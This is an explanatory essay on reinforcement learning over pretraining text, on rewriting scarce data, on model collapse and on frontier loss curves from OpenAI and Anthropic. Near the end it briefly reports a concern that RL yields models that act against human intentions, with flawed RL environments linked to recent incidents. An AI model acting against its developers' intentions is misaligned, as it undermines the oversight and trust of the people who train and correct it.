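A reward of 0 or 1 misses partial progress. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a paper from NVIDIA, instead reward a thought by how much it improves the prediction:

reward = log p(real next token, given the text and the thought) − log p(real next token, given the text alone)

If the model gives "9" a probability of 10% without thinking and 80% after a useful thought, the reward is ln(8), or about 2.1. If a misleading thought lowers the probability to 5%, the reward is about −0.7. This method needs no judge or answer key beyond the text itself.

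The probability without a thought comes from a second copy of the model, whose updates lag behind the first. If this copy were frozen, it would become too easy to beat as training went on. Without the lag, rewards would be pushed toward zero and the model would be more likely to learn degenerate strategies.

This paper has the best baselines of its kind. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 170 million tokens of text, scoring one randomly chosen token per document with 16 thoughts. They compared the result with next-token training on the same text, and with next-token training on 6 billion tokens, which took as much compute as RLP:

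| Training | Text | Average on mathematics and science tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 34.2% |
| Next-token, equal text | 170 million tokens | 35.0% |
| Next-token, equal compute | 6 billion tokens | 38.0% |
| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.4% |

RLP did better with a thirty-fifth of the text. It also worked on text from ordinary web pages, where the average reached 42.1%. But when the researchers limited the thoughts to only 64 tokens, the average fell to 11.5%, far below the untrained model's.

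Some of this lead disappears after the usual later training. In another run with the same small model, RLP scored 5.2 points higher than next-token training on an equal amount of text. After both models had the same supervised training and RL, the lead fell to 2.6 points. This comparison had no equal-compute baseline.

A test on a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model followed the same pattern. After RLP on 250 million tokens, the model averaged 61.3%, compared with 42.8% for a version pretrained on about 200 billion more tokens instead. After both had further training, they scored 68.1% and 65.3%. The first gap is too large to be mostly new knowledge, since a model can't learn much from 250 million tokens that wasn't in the 19.8 trillion it had already trained on. The RLP model had more likely learned to use what it knew and to answer in the expected form, which the other model also learned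 in the later training.

### Predicting a whole sentence

*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Tencent, describes a method called RLPT, in which the model predicts the next sentence or a missing sentence in the middle of a passage. The model can't be expected to match the exact wording, so another language model judges whether the prediction means the same as the real text.

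At first the judge required the prediction to match exactly one sentence. That worked badly because sentences vary widely in how much information they contain. One might contain a single formula and the next a complete solution, and the model often wrote several sentences' worth at once. Li and colleagues then accepted any prediction that matched the beginning of the text that followed, and results improved.

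RLPT raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and from 20.6% to 27.2% on the 2024 AIME. The 6.6-point gain on the AIME shrank to 2.3 points after ordinary RL on mathematics, when the model scored 29.9% with RLPT and 27.6% without it. The first version of the paper, from September 2025, compares RLPT only with the starting model, so it can't show whether ordinary training on the same text would have helped as much.

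| | RPT | RLP | RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts | next token | next token | next or missing sentence |
| Reward | 1 for an exact match | gain in log-probability | 1 if a judge model finds the same meaning |
| Text | 4,428 mathematics problems with solutions | up to 1 billion tokens, including web pages | Wikipedia, papers, online discussions, mathematics questions |
| Model sizes | 14 billion | 1.7, 12 and 14 billion | 3, 4 and 8 billion |
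| Baseline with equal text | yes | yes, at 1.7 billion | no |
| Baseline with equal compute | no | yes, at 1.7 billion | no |

Despite their names, none of these methods replaced pretraining. Each started from an already pretrained model, and none of the experiments used more than a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus. RLP's equal-compute result is good evidence that RL can extract more reasoning skill from a small amount of text, but nobody has shown that the advantage would last over trillions of tokens.

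The methods are also probably poor at teaching facts. If a biography says that someone was born in 1847, a model can't work out the year by reasoning about the preceding words. The models that Tan, Du and Feng trained with GRPO had the same trouble with secret codes. With next-token training, a model can memorize the date.

The real continuation of a text is also an imperfect verifier. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) calls rewards of this kind pseudo-rewards, because raw text contains no objective check. If the author made a mistake, a model that reasons its way to the right answer gets no reward.

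### Rewriting scarce text

RL can also be used to train the model that writes the training text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) presents SynPro, a system in which a small language model rewrites human documents in two ways. Rephrasing changes the wording and removes clutter left over from web pages. Reformatting changes the form, for example by turning a sentence about the military origins of the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, into a question with its answer.

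The writer learns through RL from three rewards:

- The quality reward comes from a model that grades how well written the text is.
- The faithfulness reward checks that the new text agrees with the source.
- The influence reward estimates how useful the text would be to the model in training.

Yu and Xiong estimate the influence of each new text by training a copy of the model once on a reference set of tasks, then checking how much easier the text has become for the copy to predict. A text that becomes much easier to predict presumably teaches something similar to the reference set. Measuring influence directly would require training on each new text and testing the result.

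Pretraining continues on the human and rewritten text until it stops improving the model. RL then trains the writer again, targeting what the model still hasn't learned, and the writer produces new rewrites. Three rounds of this process were enough.

To imitate a shortage, Yu and Xiong gave each model a tenth of the human text that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends. They compared SynPro with repeating that text until it stopped helping, and with training on as many tokens as SynPro used, all of them new human text:

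| Model | Human text available | Repeating it | SynPro | All-new human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion tokens | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 2.2 billion tokens | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 2 billion parameters | 4 billion tokens | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

The scores are averages over nine tests. Yu and Xiong estimate that SynPro made the human text worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repetition did. RL accounted for about half of the improvement at the smallest size, where SynPro closed 79% of the gap between repeated and all-new text, compared with 39% when the same writer used the same two operations without RL training.

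SynPro used more compute than the baseline. Its smallest model trained on 48 billion tokens, whereas repetition stopped helping at 10.9 billion, and writing the new text took additional compute. The comparison is still informative about human text, because more repetition wouldn't have helped the baseline.

SynPro's win over all-new human text is less impressive than it sounds. At 1.1 billion parameters, SynPro was ahead on only four of the nine tests, including science and common-sense questions. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the natural continuation of a passage, it scored 49.2%, against 52.6% for all-new text. Much of the rewritten text was in question-and-answer form, so part of the gain may come from its resemblance to the tests.

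The system also depended on more human text than the table shows. The models that wrote and graded the text were all pretrained, and one grader was also trained on 10,000 labels from Google's Gemini. A frontier developer already owns such models, but they learned from the developer's corpus and can't add new knowledge to it.

### Notes that earn a reward

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIT, describes SEAL, a system that rewards training text by how much it improves a model. SEAL gives a model a passage and prompts it to list the passage's implications. A copy of the model trains on those notes, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The notes that lead to the best answers become examples for training the original model to write notes.

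They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on encyclopedia passages. The figures show the share of questions answered correctly after training on one passage, or on 200 passages at once:

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's notes before RL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
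| Passage and the model's notes after RL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing. Notes helped a lot, and two rounds of RL made a 7-billion-parameter model's notes slightly more useful than those of the much stronger GPT-4.1. With 200 passages, though, most of the gain came from having notes at all, and RL added only 2.8 points.

RL is weak at teaching facts, so SEAL teaches them through next-token training and uses RL only to improve the text that presents them. SynPro does the same.

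SEAL's reward is slow to compute, because scoring each set of notes requires training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. The two rounds each covered 50 passages, with five sets of notes per passage, so computing the rewards alone would take four to six hours if done one after another. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage it trains on. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it can still see the passage.

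The model's scores on earlier passages also fell gradually as it learned new ones, although they didn't collapse. A developer could avoid this forgetting by training a new model on all the notes together, but an agent that is supposed to keep learning as it works could not.

### Successful rollouts as training text

Zweiger and colleagues found GRPO unstable for this task and used a simpler method. They sampled several sets of notes, discarded the unsuccessful ones, and trained the model on the rest by next-token prediction. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes an earlier method, STaR, that uses the same procedure.

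Next-token training on a model's own correct solutions is RL with different weights. GRPO gives wrong rollouts a negative weight. If the weights are instead the rewards, 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong rollouts drop out of the calculation, leaving ordinary next-token training on the correct ones.

Those solutions are text that any other model can learn from. The 14-billion-parameter model that Dong and colleagues started from, for example, had learned to reason by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1. A developer can therefore run RL's trial and error once and reuse the resulting solutions to mid-train or pretrain later models.

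Reinforcement learning can produce a lot of text. In the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, the model wrote roughly 100 billion tokens. If half of its rollouts were correct, that would leave about 50 billion tokens of checked solutions. But these would cover only about 52,000 problems, with well over a hundred solutions to each on average, so they would be far less useful to a later model than 50 billion tokens of varied text.

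Easy problems would also dominate the training data. With 100 rollouts per problem, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time contributes about 90 solutions, while one that it solves 1% of the time contributes about one. The developer has to correct for this, for example by keeping only a few solutions to each problem. Otherwise the next model trains mostly on problems that the last one could already solve reliably.

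### Model collapse

The standard objection to training on model-written text is model collapse. According to Yu and Xiong's summary, Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that training successive models on synthetic text erodes the tails of the distribution. This means that rare words, facts and styles disappear first.

This would happen even if models copied perfectly. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain fact. A model reproduces that frequency exactly and writes a million documents, which become the only training text for the next model. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is about 37%, and once the fact disappears, it can't return. If each later model does the same, the chance that the fact has disappeared rises to about 73% after five generations. Real models lose such facts faster because they favor typical text, and they also add mistakes.

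The simplest remedy is to keep the original human document in every training set, so that the fact stays in the data whatever the models write. SynPro does this, and it starts every round of rewriting from the human documents, so errors don't build up from one rewrite to the next. It also keeps the rewrites from earlier rounds. When Yu and Xiong discarded those, the system closed 57% of the gap to all-new text instead of 79%.

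The other remedy is to filter what the models write. Without RL, SynPro's writer often strayed from its source. Only 34.8% of its reformatted texts asked a relevant question and answered it correctly, compared with 96.1% after RL. Yu and Xiong also sorted 500 documents into eight groups by meaning. After SynPro rephrased them, 99.2% stayed in their original group, compared with 42.2% when the writer had no RL training. SynPro's text was also nearly as varied as human text, measured by how well another model could predict it.

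This evidence from 2026 is encouraging. It shows that a developer who keeps the human text can benefit from adding a great deal of model-written text, at least with models of up to 2 billion parameters. It doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because SynPro always worked from human documents and never tested a chain of models learning from one another.

Reusing rollouts carries more risk of narrowing a model's range of strategies, because filtering for correct answers doesn't bring back rare methods. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, RL had already narrowed the range of strategies that Qwen used. A model that learns from such rollouts may never see the missing strategies unless human text or an older model's solutions supply them.

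### What a verifier adds

Rewriting a document can make a claim easier to learn, but it can't show whether the claim is true, because all the information in the new version comes from the source, the writing model and chance. SynPro's faithfulness reward checks the text against the source, and its influence reward adds information about what the model being trained has yet to learn, so neither would catch an error in the source.

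A verifier that runs a program, checks a proof or measures a result can settle a question that no document answers. Suppose a model finds a working program for a new task once in 1,000 attempts. The test that identifies it provides about 10 bits of information, since log₂(1,000) ≈ 10, and the developer now has a correct solution that nobody had written down. Without the test, the model couldn't have reliably told that solution apart from its 999 failures. The same applies to a mathematical problem, even though known axioms in one sense already imply the answer.

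The value of the resulting text depends heavily on the verifier's accuracy, and most of all for hard problems. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones:

| Pass rate | Share of all rollouts that are correct and accepted | Share that are wrong but accepted | Errors in the accepted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 4.5% | 31% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.95% | 83% |

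When the model usually succeeds, the accepted text is mostly right but teaches little. At a 1% pass rate, where a correct solution would teach the most, five out of six accepted solutions are wrong, and a later model would train on these errors as if they were good text. To keep errors to 5% of the accepted text at that pass rate, the verifier could accept only about one of every 1,900 wrong solutions. An exact proof checker can meet that standard far more easily than a language model grading an essay.

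## What frontier models show about gains from pretraining and from RL

Most experiments that compare pretraining with RL use small models, so they can't show what each has contributed to the strongest ones. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that help show this. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's models improved greatly while their pretraining barely changed, so most of the progress came from RL and other later training. Pretraining then improved quickly in 2026, which means developers had not exhausted it.

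### The case that pretraining had stalled

*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an autumn 2025 article in the AI news publication Transformer, traces the idea that gains from pretraining had stalled to headlines from a year earlier, when AI companies were reportedly getting too little from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this. It was a larger pretrained model without o1's long reasoning, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI itself considered it worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

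GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the trend. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's training used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifteenth of that, but labels the estimate speculative. It also thinks GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on one base model. If so, OpenAI kept the same pretrained model throughout its first year of reasoning models.

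This history has two possible explanations. Larger pretraining runs may have stopped helping, as one would expect from the data wall. Or they may still have helped but cost more than other ways of improving a model.

### Why developers might have paused

Transformer's article argues for the second explanation. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them for about three months. OpenAI also needed GPUs to serve its users and run experiments. Releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require ten times as much computing capacity each year, which You considered unrealistic.

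Scaling up RL took much less compute than scaling up pretraining at the time, because RL had started as a small part of training. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". In other words, he expected developers to go back to pretraining once further gains from RL also required multiplying the compute.

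Using more compute did not guarantee a better model either. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. But Grok 4 scored 147.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, while GPT-5 scored 150.0. Transformer reports a suspicion that xAI lacked its competitors' improved algorithms. Roughly half of Grok 4's compute may have gone to RL, so its result is no stronger as evidence for RL than for pretraining.

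### Guesses about the larger models that followed

Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Some outside observers think they were the first models since GPT-4 to gain ability through a much larger pretraining run, and that in the years between, developers had used better pretraining mainly to cut costs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4 on Epoch AI's index, 3.4 points above GPT-5. Neither that score nor outsiders' estimates of available hardware can show how Google divided its compute between pretraining and RL.

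People made similar guesses about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd suggests that its jump in ability might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute, but he warns that Mythos is a single data point.

Developers themselves said little about the separate gains from pretraining and RL. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its next main model, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but doesn't say how much each contributed.

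### What OpenAI measured

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (22 November 2026), reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki sees training as building a better compressor, because a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits.

OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity, another name for the same quantity, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). Perplexity is e raised to that number. A loss of 0.904 means a perplexity of 2.47, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about two and a half equally likely tokens.

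The chart covers 13 models, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR. OpenAI tested all of them on the same sample of its internal code. Web text would be a poor choice because a model may have memorized it in training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team had already chosen internal code for this reason. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a team member's joke that "a model is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single repository that holds all of a company's code.

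The figures describe each model before RL. Letting the model reason first doesn't lower its loss, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The chart therefore isolates the effect of pretraining fairly well, although pretraining text can include solutions that earlier models learned to write through RL.

### Three flat years and a steep one

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. After that, loss changed little for almost three years, except with GPT-4.5. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure.

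The loss began to fall faster with GPT-5.3. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the released models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. According to those lines, it fell by about 0.12 in nine months of 2026, compared with 0.07 over the previous three years. OpenAI also plotted an unreleased model with an even lower loss, but Cotra and colleagues left it out of the fit.

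Lower loss has usually come with greater ability. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI associates its first groundbreaking results in mathematics with a loss of about 0.76, and expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. But nobody could have predicted those abilities from the loss alone, and the mathematics model had also gone through RL.

The flat stretch may be partly an artifact. GPT-4o introduced a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for the change. If a piece of code had 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one, GPT-4's total loss would be 1,000 × 0.91 = 910. A newer model with a loss of 0.904 per token would have a total loss of 950 × 0.904 ≈ 859, or 0.859 per old token. The chart would show an improvement of 0.006, but the real improvement would be about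 0.05. Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Thezvi doubts it, but OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

The chart also measures prediction only on code. A developer that adds more code to its training mix could lower this loss without improving the model's knowledge of history or law. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would help show whether the sudden improvement in 2026 came from larger runs or better methods.

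### The same loss with very different abilities

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss curve, which Jared Kaplan (2026) published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news summary, explains that outsiders can compare how fast the curves fall but not their loss values, because each company measured loss on its own code.

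Kaplan also compared loss with Anthropic's internal index of overall ability, called AECI. Oaoage gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Epoch AI's independent index shows a similar gap, with 129.3 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and 147.1 for o3. The matching losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are consistent with SemiAnalysis's report that they share a base model. All three use the same tokenizer, so this comparison avoids the problem with GPT-4.

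GPT-4.5 did better here than its reputation suggests. It scored ten points above GPT-4o, so the larger pretraining run did help. If a 0.028 drop in loss adds ten points, the 0.002 drop between GPT-4o and o3 would add less than one. This rate can't be exact because it comes from a single pair of models, but the effect of pretraining would have to be far larger to explain o3's lead.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Thezvi reads the loss of OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 as similar to GPT-4.5's, yet GPT-5.5 scored 158.6 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's. The two indexes differ by about two points on both GPT-4o and o3, so most of this gap of more than 20 points is probably real.

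### How much of the gap belongs to RL

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. That is reasonable, but other things also changed between the two models.

The most obvious difference is thinking time. GPT-4o answers almost immediately, while o3 may write thousands of tokens of reasoning first. Some of the 22 points therefore come from the extra compute o3 uses on each question. But RL taught o3 to use that compute well, so the effects of RL and extra compute can't be separated by simple subtraction.

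Comparing o1 with o3 is more informative, because both reason at length and have nearly the same loss. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between them, and the score rose by 6.5 points. It had risen by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1, when OpenAI introduced both large-scale RL and long reasoning. So most of the total gain came from switching to this new kind of model, and much less from then giving it more RL. OpenAI surely made other changes between o1 and o3, so the extra RL would account for less than the full 6.5 points.

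Mid-training could also account for some of the gap. A developer can add selected mathematics and reasoning text before RL without much effect on how well the model predicts OpenAI's internal code. Mao and colleagues showed with OLMo-2 that even a little mid-training can greatly change how a model responds to RL. OpenAI hasn't published what it added to o1 or o3 between pretraining and RL, so outsiders can't rule out similar mid-training.

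Ordinary improvements in post-training also continued during this period. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 137.5 on Epoch AI's index, about eight points above GPT-4o. It may have had a lower loss than GPT-4o, but some of the gain probably came from better training data and methods that OpenAI could also use for o3.

The 22 points are therefore an upper estimate of what RL added. RL probably accounts for most of them if we include the thinking it made useful, and perhaps half or less if we don't. The exact split matters less for the data wall, because OpenAI got the whole improvement without a base model that was noticeably better at predicting text. It could have done the same if new web text had already run out.

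### Whether text limits models below 10²⁶ FLOP

On the day of Kaplan's post, his co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some with far less. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's compute and credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

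In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says the figure includes RL. Vladimir Nesov points out in the same thread that "most" allows exceptions. The largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and he thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. McCandlish's statement therefore doesn't settle whether Mythos's jump came from a larger training run.

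By the token-demand formula, a pretraining run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter and 183 trillion at 2,000. Training on 183 trillion tokens would take less than two passes through the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text in Epoch AI's estimate, and repeating text once is nearly as useful as training on new text. If half the compute went to RL, the 183 trillion would fall to 129 trillion.

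Total supply therefore didn't force Anthropic to stop pretraining at this scale. But a developer may not have access to every usable page, and good text on a particular subject can run out much sooner than text in general. And a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at 2,000 tokens per parameter would need 577 trillion tokens, which is nearly six passes through the distinct text and more than the 300 trillion that Epoch AI counts as the effective stock. A developer could still train at 20 tokens per parameter on 58 trillion tokens, but the model would be ten times larger and much more expensive to run.

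Data from other developers fit McCandlish's point about algorithms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index (149.7), and Epoch AI estimates that it used a seventh of GPT-5's compute. Later developers can learn from earlier models' outputs and from published research, so not all of this reduction in compute comes from more efficient training.

### What a limit on pretraining would do

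Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support a safety proposal. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to stay within them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees three problems with using loss.

A limit on loss would ignore gains from RL. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, notes that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Developers could also manipulate the loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

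Kaplan's remaining objection is that if developers can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into RL, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

This argument assumes only that RL would be the best option left if a rule closed off pretraining. RL could then attract the freed chips and researchers even if it were a poor replacement. How much the rule would slow progress, however, depends on how good a replacement RL is. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for developers to reach a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone, although they say it is unclear to what extent further post-training needs better base models.

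The experimental evidence is less favorable to RL. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models with more pretraining improved faster under RL, and Khatri and colleagues' larger model passed the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. If frontier models behave the same way, a developer limited to an old base model could keep improving it for some time, but each gain would take more compute than it would with a better one. Neither experiment used a frontier model, so we can't tell from them how soon that would happen.

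A shortage of text would push developers toward RL for the same reason as a legal limit on loss, but they could still lower the loss with better algorithms, more compute on the same text, or model-written data. A legal limit would prevent them from using such improvements in a new frontier model. Larsen and colleagues worry that unused algorithms would accumulate under such a limit, so that a company that broke it could catch up very quickly.

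### How the predictions fared

After late 2024, OpenAI's released models, apart from GPT-4.5, barely improved on the published measure until early 2026. The loss then fell about seven times faster than before. The late-2024 claim that pretraining had stalled was therefore quite accurate about OpenAI's next year but wrong about what followed. Anthropic's pretraining has kept improving too. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, describes an Anthropic chart that includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

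McGrew and others who expected only a pause were right about the outcome. Their explanation, that developers were waiting for hardware and using up the RL gains that took little compute, is plausible but harder to check. Epoch AI's researchers also expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI hasn't published either figure. None of the disclosures contradicts You's prediction that no pretraining run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

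Sutskever's prediction that pretraining "as we know it" would end is hard to judge, because he left open what might replace it. He was right that reasoning and agents would become major sources of progress. Epoch AI found that capability growth nearly doubled from April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and RL. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat during that period, which is good evidence for the view that RL could keep progress going without better pretraining.

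Ord's prediction that further RL would become expensive hasn't been cleanly tested. He expected a further 10- to 100-fold increase in RL to bring perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning. Models kept improving in 2026, but pretraining improved too, so their scores can't show what RL would have achieved on an unchanged base model.

The data wall hasn't been clearly tested either. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers would use up public human text within a range of years beginning in 2026, the year OpenAI's loss fell fastest. A prediction that progress would already be slowing would have been wrong. But if most frontier runs are still below 10²⁶ FLOP, they haven't reached the scale at which the total amount of text should matter most.
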